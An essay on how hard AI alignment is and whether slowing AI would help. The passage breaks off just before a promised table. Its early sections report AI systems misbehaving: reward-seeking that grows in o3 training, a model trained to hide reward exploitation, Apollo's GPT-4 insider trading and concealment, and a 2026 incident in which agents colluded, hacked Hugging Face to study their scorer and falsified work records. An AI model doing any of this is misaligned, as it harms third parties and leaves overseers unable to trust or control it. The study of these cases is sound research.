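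A reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of computer code while the developers prefer another, and the second copy learned the reverse. They then counted how often each copy used the first style:

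grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the developers prefer it.

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only the developers' wishes would have a negative gap, and one that was influenced by neither the grader nor the developers would have a gap of zero.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards good results. This run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The pattern extended to honesty in one test, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to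 finish its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. The average gap was 86 points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not learned to cheat as deeply.

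The main result comes from a single training run that left out the safety training a released model would receive, so it does not show how strongly the released o3 sought reward. It does show that ordinary capabilities training can make a model's good behaviour depend more on what the model thinks is being graded. Developers may also struggle to remove this dependence through further training, since punishing bad behaviour could just teach the model more about what the grader punishes.

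The system cards that developers publish with new models contain related signs. As Højmark and colleagues recount, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. A model can be aware of a grader without aiming to please it, but it needs that awareness to act on such an aim.

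Feedback on alignment is worse than feedback on capabilities, but research can improve it. The study above is itself a new way to measure something that ordinary tests miss. Auditing has produced similar progress. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public copy of the model for others to practise on, and report that methods from the exercise informed audits of Anthropic's commercial models.

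### Less room for error

A failed attempt to make a model more capable usually wastes money and computing time, and the researchers try again. They can also try again after most alignment failures. But if a system powerful enough to take control from people were misaligned, nobody could correct the mistake.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that nothing about alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work. On this view, the solution might be short, and most of the difficulty is finding it without the decades of failed attempts that usually come before such a textbook.

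If each of 50 new systems has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A car maker could tolerate that risk and would learn from any failure. But if one failure would be fatal and society wanted to keep the total risk below 1%, each system's chance of failure would have to be below about 1 in 5,000.

The usual reply is that researchers will get warnings from weaker systems. Developers release new models often, each somewhat stronger than the last, so weaker systems will probably try to take control and fail before any system could succeed. Researchers can study those failures and fix them, so the chances in the calculation would fall over time. A new system is also less likely to bring a fatal surprise if it is only slightly stronger than one people already understand.

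How well this works depends on whether dangerous systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* describes problems that someone who foresaw them could easily solve, but whose early forms can be fixed without a general solution. Developers would patch each early case and find out too late that the patches don't work on dangerous systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Amodei, who expects trouble especially when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it could then do many more things, including deceiving people. He estimates a 25% chance that AI turns out very badly.

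### The Hugging Face incident

A warning of this kind came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and started tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behavior for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to its servers.

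Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. Within hours they found a general way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and others looked for ways to falsify the record. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, which all appeared to be small experiments.

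The agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong wanted to honour one agent that judged the plan malicious and declined to take part.

The incident is strong evidence that current training does not reliably produce agents that respect limits when cheating would help them succeed. It is also a case of the Lance Armstrong problem, since the agents tried to make cheating look like honest work. But they were not trying to take power, and in the cases the investigators saw, they tried to fool the scorer, not people. They did not seem to be trying to falsify their written reasoning, so the investigators could read much of their planning. Nearly all the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release,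 and for the tests OpenAI had switched off some safeguards against hacking. Better isolation would have prevented much of the damage even if the agents' motives had been the same.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the incident was much worse than she had expected. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved a single agent changing a test so that it would pass. Compared with those cases, the attack feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months leading agents will be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, but she doesn't expect them to be able to take over the world by then. If she is right, one of Cotton-Barratt's reasons for expecting a low safety tax at the human level is weaker, because it depends on companies noticing systems that work against them from within.

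The incident supports both sides of the argument about warnings. The failure happened in systems too weak to do irreversible harm, it became public, and outsiders learned a great deal from it. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so earlier signs did not lead the company to prevent the attack. Cotra also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, since future agents could hide their actions better and companies could cover up the problem.

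### The case that alignment is easier than feared

In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have far more control over an AI than parents or employers have over people. Parents and employers can use only words, rewards and punishments, yet they usually get acceptable behaviour. Developers can read and change every number in a model, run it repeatedly in any situation they can simulate, and train the whole system directly towards the behaviour they want. Belrose and Pope also argue that basic human values are simple enough, and common enough in text, for a model to learn them well before it becomes dangerous. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

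Karnofsky calls AI models black boxes and Belrose and Pope call them white boxes, but both sides agree that developers have complete access to a model's numbers and little understanding of them. They disagree about whether access is enough without understanding. Training can push a model towards good behaviour without anyone understanding how, but it pushes towards whatever scores well, and the study of o3 suggests that this can include aiming for the score itself.

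Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, gave different reasons in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach*. He argued that researchers need only align a system just good enough to do alignment research better than they can, and then check its work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Leike thinks this is feasible because judging work is generally easier than producing it. For example, a reviewer might spend an afternoon reading a paper that took a year to write.

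The Hugging Face investigation gives a small test of that last claim. Wijk and colleagues had far too much data to read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only parts of them. They took a long time to notice some errors, and could not rule out that the agents had misled them on purpose. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. Even if judging a single piece of work is easier than producing it, that helps little when AI produces work faster than people can read it. Barak, too, thinks AI should take a growing part in safety research, but warns against expecting an "AI scientist" to solve the problem for everyone.

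Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives some grounds for optimism, including that developers could use AI systems to check each other. The incident counts against simple versions of this idea, because hundreds of agents readily cooperated, without being told to, against the system that was supposed to grade them.

The most direct evidence for optimism is that models' measured behaviour has improved in some respects. In a 2025 study of scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research used a fairly simple method, training o3 to reason about rules against covert action before it acted. On tests unlike those used in training, the share of cases in which it took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore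 disappear when the model thinks it is not being tested.

### Scales for an unknown difficulty

Nobody has shown how hard alignment is, and experts have a poor record of predicting how hard technical problems will be. Lord Kelvin dismissed heavier-than-air flight a few years before the Wright brothers flew, and Albert Einstein saw no sign in 1934 that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. Several writers have therefore proposed spreading their confidence over a range of possible difficulties.

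The best-known scale of how hard alignment might be comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who proposed it in 2023. It runs from trivial to impossible, with three comparisons in between. Alignment could be like building the steam engine, which inventors improved by trial and error before anyone understood the physics. It could be harder, like the Apollo programme, which took years of careful work by a huge organisation, or harder still, like P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation that researchers have failed to answer for half a century. Olah assigns a probability to each region of the scale instead of choosing one, and sees safety research as gradually dealing with the easier cases and moving on to harder ones.

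The scale ranks problems by the amount and kind of work they need, but not by how much room they leave for error. Steam boilers exploded and killed people for decades while engineers learned to build them. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes this point about plans to have AI solve alignment. Such plans use untried methods on a problem of unknown difficulty, and failure could kill everyone. Even if the problem is easy, the methods are still untried and failure could still kill everyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes a similar position on the whole field, according to Transformer. He thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies will not produce it without regulation.

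How much a delay would help also depends on the probability of each level of difficulty. Suppose powerful AI is five years away, and there is a 40% chance that the safety work needs two more years, a 40% chance that it needs seven and a 20% chance that it needs thirty. Without a delay, there is a 60% chance that the safety work finishes too late. A three-year delay cuts this to 20%, because work that needs seven years would then finish in time. Another ten years of delay would not reduce it further. Extra time matters most if alignment is moderately hard, so people who think it nearly trivial and people who think it nearly impossible can both conclude that a short slowdown would achieve little.

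## Whether alignment research is at an earlier stage

How much a field can do with three more years depends on how far along it is. If researchers still disagree about what they are trying to build, they may spend the time arguing rather than carrying out a detailed plan. The case for slowing AI rests on the assumption that alignment research is at an earlier stage than capabilities research, but "earlier stage" could mean several things.

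A field may be at an earlier stage than another if it is younger, if its researchers disagree more about what the problem is, or if they have fewer shared measures of progress or fewer methods they can teach a newcomer. Age is the weakest of these signs. Philosophers agree much less about free will than chemists do about atoms, even though they have been studying it for far longer.

### Paradigms and stages

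The best-known account of how a science matures is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a body of theories, tools and assumptions. As *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* explains, a paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles and the means of solving them. Kuhn called this everyday puzzle-solving "normal science". Without a paradigm, each researcher has to start from the foundations. Before Newton, for example, writers on optics held rival theories of what light was, and each had to begin by defending one.

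People who work on alignment often call it "pre-paradigmatic". *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note on the term, uses it to mean that researchers have no agreed concepts, theories or methods, though they largely agree on which problems need them. *Disagreements about Alignment* says the term suggests that a paradigm will eventually arrive, but that researchers may never agree on which approaches could work, because alignment does not follow the standard scientific method. That seems a real possibility for superintelligence, since nobody can run the experiment that would show which approaches work.

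But a field can have a paradigm and still be wrong. *Introduction: Kuhnian paradigms in AI* points out that normal science can continue under a failing theory if its supporters ignore the evidence against it. AI researchers spent decades trying to build intelligence out of hand-written rules and logic. They had textbooks and well-taught methods, but most of the field later abandoned the approach for neural networks.

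MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) describes a scheme in which a problem starts as philosophy, becomes mathematics and then becomes engineering. This scheme suits alignment better because it ends with something that works. MIRI's example is causality. Philosophers argued for centuries over whether anyone can learn what causes what, and whether that always takes an experiment. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others proved that observation alone is sometimes enough. Suppose rain and a garden sprinkler are unrelated in general, but on days when the grass is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have run if it did not rain. That pattern is consistent with rain and the sprinkler both wetting the grass, but not with wet grass causing the other two. Engineers then wrote software that finds such patterns in seconds.

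MIRI thought some parts of the alignment problem were further along than others in moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. It considered the broad aim, an AI that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself to become smarter, to be still philosophy, though researchers had formalized toy versions of two pieces of it. "Superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that agents who know they reason alike can cooperate without communicating, was mostly mathematics, with some of the engineering done.

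According to MIRI, people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. Solomonoff induction is a formal recipe for prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some sophisticated thinkers had declared that it solved the problem of learning from experience, but MIRI argued that it fell short for subtle reasons. Because a similar mistake in the first self-improving AI could be fatal, MIRI adopted Bostrom's description of the work as "philosophy with a deadline".

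### The two fields in 2026

Capabilities research is decades older than alignment research. AI got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and MIRI opened in 2000. But much of the AI research between those dates was on rule-based systems. In research on current systems, the two fields are nearly the same age. Christiano and colleagues published experiments in training language models on human feedback in 2019, and OpenAI released GPT-3 a year later. Alignment took longer to become a profession. According to *AI in 2025*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, the group held its first Alignment Workshop a few months after ChatGPT came out. The one in December 2025 drew more than 300 people.

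Capabilities researchers disagree about methods, but they would mostly recognise success if they saw it. Alignment researchers now agree on a good deal too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a high level of expert agreement on what to study. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

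The field is still split on what would count as a solution to alignment, which is harder to agree on than a list of topics. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's position as an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which competent and moderately cautious companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. In MIRI's terms, Amodei treats alignment as mostly engineering, while Mowshowitz and Lifland think an essential part of it has not reached that stage.

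The widest gap is in measurement. Capabilities researchers can measure progress with prediction loss and time horizons, while about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked general ability. Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities and use are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the risks. Models' ability to detect tests is already a major practical obstacle. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to check that oversight.

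Alignment researchers can teach a newcomer more than the word "pre-paradigmatic" suggests. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that develops training methods, datasets and tests, which is familiar work for a machine-learning graduate. The maturity of the methods varies a lot across safety research. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of AI systems comparatively mature, but common standards and companies that adopt them are missing. Managing large groups of interacting agents is still an open research problem. Bengio and colleagues also think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which makes those incidents failures of practice rather than signs of an immature science.

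Alignment research therefore seems to have two parts at different stages. Making today's assistants behave as intended is engineering, with methods that people can learn and improve. Nobody can yet teach a newcomer how to establish that a system is safe when it can recognize tests despite its testers' efforts to disguise them. If that second problem determines whether powerful AI is dangerous, then alignment research is at an earlier stage than capabilities research.

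Even so, a field at an early stage does not necessarily have a long way to go. Causality was a philosophical topic for centuries, but once the mathematics was developed, working software soon followed. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 forum post, did not estimate when alignment would get the breakthroughs it needed, because the field was so new that it was unclear whether even decades would be enough.

### When early work pays

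An earlier start might have helped less than it seems. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that an hour of the same work can be worth far more in one decade than in another.

The reason to wait is that dangers are harder to see clearly the further off they are, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem was the critical one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

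Several kinds of work are nevertheless worth more if people do them early. One is course setting, or working out which direction to take, because an earlier correction saves more effort. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, brings benefits for longer if it happens early. Growth brings in money and people who can do the work later, and Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours. Research with a lot of serial depth, meaning many steps that must be done in order, also needs an early start. Ord was least certain about this last kind, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

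Ord guessed that specific research done too early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Ord advised concentrating on growth, self-improvement and course setting over the following decade and doing more specific research after that. Ord allowed for some early specific research, for instance to test whether a risk was credible or to win academic respect for the subject.

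All this assumed that a lot of time remained. In a survey of 174 experts, the median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. Ord therefore assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. If a movement grows 10% a year, one hour of work becomes about 11 hours after 25 years (1.1²⁵), but only about three after 12. On Ord's schedule, the shift towards specific research would have come around 2024, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

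A commenter on the Global Priorities Project analysis suggested that AI could arrive in either 10 years or 50. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that early research is worth 1 if AI comes soon and 0.1 if it comes late. Research postponed for 20 years is worth nothing if AI comes soon and 1 if it comes late. Early research then has an expected value of 0.55 and postponed research 0.5, so even Ord's steep discount does not justify waiting. Another commenter doubted that a movement could grow without doing research, because people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk about it.

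### What lasted from the early work

The record since then partly supports Ord. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described problems that machine-learning researchers could start to study. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Another was scalable oversight. Both are central to alignment research today, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer gave a striking example of reward hacking. Researchers also now test models for signs of a problem Bostrom warned of in *Superintelligence*, that an AI might behave well only while it was weak.

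MIRI's mathematics has had much less influence on how developers train models. MIRI studied self-modification in AIs that could prove things about their successors' code, and cooperation between programs that could read each other's code. A language model is billions of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret, so there is little to prove such theorems about. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant had already said that the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other techniques, very unlike a design made with safety in mind from the start.

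Descriptions of problems have lasted better than solutions, because they usually depend less on how the AI works. RLHF is a solution that has lasted, but its developers were already working with neural networks. Some critics think the early theory was worse than useless, because it taught people to expect AI systems that rigidly maximise a single goal. Its defenders can answer that the theorists were trying to understand intelligent agents in general, and that this may matter more once AI systems start designing their successors.

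### Weak models and lost years

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even experimental work had to wait for more capable models. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if pacing gave them an extra year or two to study these models.

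Some recent findings fit this view. ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and not tell the user. The model then praised Nazis and recommended murder as a solution to marital problems in unrelated conversations. Researchers could hardly have found this in a model too weak to write working code or hold a conversation.

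But the bacteria comparison goes too far. Anthropic's own researchers described induction heads in 2022, and OpenAI's work on GPT-3 that year produced a method still in use. In late 2023, Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio under pressure to do well. It traded on an insider tip and usually hid the reason from its manager. Researchers could therefore learn something about deception from 2023 models, though much less than from models that deceive people in the course of real work.

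On the opposing view, the years before good models existed were the time to do theory. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a 2025 forum post, asks whether aligning a superintelligence will take 10 to 30 years of serial research, the kind Nate Soares worries about losing. If so, the slow years before 2023 were valuable regardless of what models could do then, and one or two more years now will not be nearly enough. Leike's plan to align a system just good enough to take over the research would avoid most of that wait, if people could trust the system with questions they cannot answer themselves.

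Which years of delay are most useful depends on which of these views is right. If experiments on strong models matter most, a year of delay is more useful the closer AI is to being dangerous. For this reason, Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that companies that cannot get a global pause should save any lead until the last moment, when they can do alignment research with the most advanced AI. He still calls the plan dangerous. If theory matters most, waiting until then wastes years in which theorists could have been working.

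## Whether more researchers can make up for less time

More researchers can largely make up for lost years when the work is parallel, meaning that many people can do it at the same time. Ten people can try a thousand prompts on a chatbot in about a tenth of the time one person would take, because no prompt depends on the result of another. In serial work, each step has to wait for the one before. For example, nobody can prove a theorem about safe goals until somebody has found a good definition of a goal, and hiring a hundred more mathematicians to work on the proof would not help before then.

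The case for slowing AI depends on safety research having longer chains of steps that must be done in order than capabilities research does. If it does, a large increase in money and staff speeds up the arrival of powerful AI more than it speeds up progress on safety.

### Yudkowsky's argument about growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky said he thought safe AI has better odds in a world whose economy grows 1% a year than in one that grows 4%. A richer world has more researchers working on both safe and unsafe AI, but he expected growth to help unsafe AI more, because separate teams can build its parts at the same time and because it makes better use of computing power. Safe AI depends on insights that build on one another, above all a theory of how an AI can rewrite itself without changing its goals. Yudkowsky was asking whether a conscientious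 person should promote growth when the chance arose. He did not propose holding the economy back, which he thought would have a tiny effect and could be risky.

In the comments, Christiano objected that the argument needs five claims to hold at once:

1. The choice between safe and unsafe AI matters more than anything else for the future.
2. AI will come fairly soon, and the relevant work has begun.
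3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
4. The main obstacle to such a theory is the number of steps that have to follow one another.
5. A slightly richer economy noticeably changes how much AI research people do side by side.

Christiano gave each of these at most an even chance, and less than a 1% chance that all of them held. He guessed that even if they all held, one year of 1% higher productivity would make the future 0.002% worse, so the expected loss was about 0.00002%. He thought the benefit from a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

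Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes, and that the same method would make a Moon landing look impossible. He put odds of 5 or 10 to 1 (83–91%) on the first claim and at least 10 to 1 (about 91%) on the last. He merged the third and fourth into the claim that safe AI involves problems of insight that are harder to divide than the work on unsafe AI, and gave it odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 (67–80%). He thought the second claim was unnecessary, since even 80 years would not have made him relax. Multiplying these probabilities gives 51–66%. This somewhat understates his confidence, because he did not regard the claims as independent, but the argument was far from certain even on his own numbers.

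Christiano also doubted that growth makes research more parallel. He argued that if a million skilled workers appeared this year and left the next, they would affect AI safety only if much of the relevant work was being done this year. He expected growth to speed up what people are trying to do, such as learning and governing well, more than it speeds up wars and accidents, so fewer wars would happen before the world reached any given level of technology. Yudkowsky answered that people would still reach that level after fewer years of thought.

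Another reply to Yudkowsky was that economic growth helps serial work when it makes each person more productive. If the economy grows but the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with a self-driving car, for example, has more hours to think, and can finish alone a series of steps that would otherwise pass to a successor, who would first have to learn the earlier work. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if growth mainly adds researchers, rather than making each one more productive.

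These objections are weaker against the case for slowing capabilities research. Slowing it delays the deadline directly, so the case doesn't depend on how economic growth affects AI research, though it still depends on whether safety research is more serial than capabilities research.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares illustrated the argument with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take one person five years each. The other 100 form four 25-year chains, none of which can be finished faster.

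With 40 researchers, four can each take a chain while the other 36 each do five of the short pieces, one after another. Everyone finishes in 25 years, a year before a 26-year deadline. With 184 researchers, 180 can each do one short piece and finish in five years, but the chains still take 25. If the deadline moves to 24 years, the four researchers on the chains miss it by a year, however many others join the field.

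In general, a project needs at least

max(W/N, L) years,

where W is the total work in person-years, N is the number of people and L is the length of the longest chain. Computer scientists use the same rule for programs that run on many processors, and call W/L the parallelism of the program. In Soares's model it is 1,000/25, or 40, and the 41st researcher saves no time.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967, describes the same limit. If a share p of a task can go s times faster and the rest cannot, the whole task goes

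1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. One person would need 1,000 years for the work in Soares's model, and the longest chain makes up 2.5% of that. However large s becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/0.025, which is again 40. For smaller teams the law gives a later finish than Soares's model, because it assumes that the parallel work waits for the serial part.

Adding people can also slow a project down. The software engineer Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," a rule now known as Brooks's law. Experienced staff must stop work to train newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows from 10 in a team of five to 190 in a team of 20. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. It applies to projects that are already late, and managers can often avoid the problem by adding people early or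 by dividing the work into parts with few connections. For alignment, this suggests that a researcher hired well before the deadline would help more than one hired in the final months.

### Two units of alignment for one of capabilities

Some researchers defend work that advances capabilities by arguing that it advances alignment more, say by two units for every one. Soares thinks most such work does more harm than good, because the alignment progress is usually on problems that many researchers could work on in parallel, while the capabilities progress shortens the time left for work that has to be done in sequence.

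His model shows how this can happen. Suppose the 40 researchers have a deadline of 26 years, and a project immediately completes 100 person-years of parallel safety work but brings the deadline forward to 24 years. The remaining 900 person-years would take 40 people 22.5 years if all of it were divisible. By total work alone, the field's margin has grown from one year to a year and a half. But the chains still take 25 years, so the researchers would have met the original deadline but will miss the new one by a year.

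Soares also considers a capabilities researcher who wants to reach dangerous systems soon, study them and stop just short of catastrophe. The researcher expects to have few years left by then but many more people, since the best minds will turn to alignment once a misaligned AI exists. Soares doubts the world would stop there. Even if it did, he thinks some ideas need years of one person's thought, as general relativity did. He also believes technical fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a generation raised on them finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it.

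He is more favourable to theoretical research on what agents and goals are, even when it might advance capabilities. This research contributes to the serial part, and he thinks the people who do it are less likely to publish record-breaking systems. This exception could be harmful, because he also thinks that unusual research is likely to speed up AI a lot if it speeds it up at all.

### How serial alignment research is

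One of Soares's readers pointed out that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering projects often speed up greatly in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could help. Soares himself thinks some alignment research can be done in parallel. For instance, a large number of people could study the first artificial mind. Experiments on how current models behave are also easier to divide among researchers than theory is.

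The premise that more researchers can't make up for less time is therefore plausible for the theoretical part of alignment but weak for the rest. Separate teams can test different models or search the same model for a hidden objective. They would find it harder to divide up the question of what would prove a superintelligence safe. If Ord's guess of a couple of years' head start is right, even the theoretical part would not need a long delay.

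Soares's second reason for expecting extra researchers to save little time is that the most original ones do not "stack". He sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's research and Christiano's, and each new leader tends to pursue a different direction. Assistants might double a leader's speed. But if every direction takes 30 years to reach a solution, the field succeeds 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others follow.

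Uncertainty about how long each direction takes weakens this argument. Suppose each direction takes 30 years on average, and its chance of succeeding in the next month stays the same however long people have worked on it. With ten independent directions, the first success comes after three years on average, the same as if ten people had divided one project perfectly. But if every direction needs at least 20 years, followed by a random wait that averages ten, ten directions cut the expected time only from 30 years to 21. Extra directions also raise the chance that any succeed at all, which matters when most fail. If each has a 5% chance of ever working, the chance that at least one works is 40% with ten directions and 92% with 50.

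Institutions can also divide work that looks serial. Peer review lets mathematicians build on a result without repeating all the thought behind it, and one of Yudkowsky's readers credited it with helping them explore new areas quickly. Another reader thought alignment researchers fail to combine their efforts partly because their community rewards people for inventing their own frameworks, while academics usually have to build on earlier work to get published. If so, funders and journals could change those incentives. Soares tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in one direction and failed each time, though he allows that others might succeed.

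The history of quantum mechanics partly supports both sides. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg found the first full version of the theory 25 years later, a gap as long as Soares's chains. Paul Dirac published a standard textbook in 1930. The years of confusion were hard to shorten, but once physicists had the right concepts, many of them could apply the theory at the same time.

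### Chains in capabilities research

Capabilities research also has steps that must happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

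The same is true of AI research, because many of the calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes advances such as faster chips. A company also couldn't skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that just storing all possible versions of a model with ten trillion parameters would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

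If capabilities research also has long chains of steps that must be done in order, some ways of slowing it would delay powerful AI more than others. Suppose powerful AI needs 4,000 more person-years of work, the longest chain takes ten years, and 2,000 people are working on it. They could finish in two years if all the work could be done in parallel, but the chain makes it take ten. Halving the staff would not delay powerful AI, because 1,000 people could still do the work within those ten years. If the chain included 20 large training runs, a rule that added a three-month wait before each one would delay powerful AI by five years.

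Yudkowsky's claim requires only that capabilities research have shorter chains of serial work than safety research. Developers who do not care about safety have more designs to choose from, and can take whichever has the shortest chain. One of his readers countered that progress in computer chips was more clearly limited by serial work than safety research was. The reader argued that the chip industry had so much money that it had probably used up the gains from working in parallel, while safety research had hardly begun to.

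The two chains may also be linked. Researchers could not interpret the internal features of small networks trained on handwritten digits, but could mostly interpret those of larger networks trained on photographs. Some steps in safety research may likewise have to wait for better models.

That does not automatically justify building the models sooner. For example, a chain of safety research might take 25 years, with the first ten years of work able to start now and the other 15 requiring a model that will not exist until year 12. The research would then finish in year 27, one year after a deadline in year 26. Bringing all capabilities forward by two years would let the research finish in year 25, but it would also move the deadline to year 24, so the research would still be a year late. Building models sooner helps only if it brings the useful model forward by more than the dangerous one.

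### One generation of models at a time

Soares's model treats alignment as one problem with one deadline. But developers may be able to align the current generation of models with rough practical methods, and use those models to help develop methods for the next. One of his readers called this "alignment escape velocity". No step would then need 25 years of theory, as long as each new set of methods was ready before the models that needed it.

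Whether adding researchers works depends on how often new generations of AI arrive. If each generation needs new safety methods that take a year to develop, and generations arrive every 18 months, safety research keeps up indefinitely. If they arrive every six months, it falls another six months behind each time and is two and a half years late after five generations. Slowing AI to one generation a year would be enough for safety research to keep up, so this is a better argument for pacing AI development than for a long pause.

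The plan fails if some generation needs a new theory instead of an improved version of the old craft. Soares expects only a handful of years between the first weak AGI and much stronger systems, which would leave little time to develop the theory. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a weaker standard than the complete proof of safety that some critics think he and Soares demand. Both men think current methods would fail to meet even this weaker standard.

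Another of Soares's critics argued that if alignment needs decades of theory, humanity is probably doomed, so researchers should assume that experiments will suffice. That may be sensible advice for someone who cannot affect the deadline, but it is a poor reason to reject a slowdown, which could let humanity survive some of the cases where alignment is harder.

### Changing the numbers

The toy model supports Soares because its longest chain takes 25 years and its deadline is at almost the same point. The result changes with different numbers. The table keeps the total at 1,000 person-years and the deadline at 24 years, and is based on the assumption that all work outside the longest chain can be divided freely.

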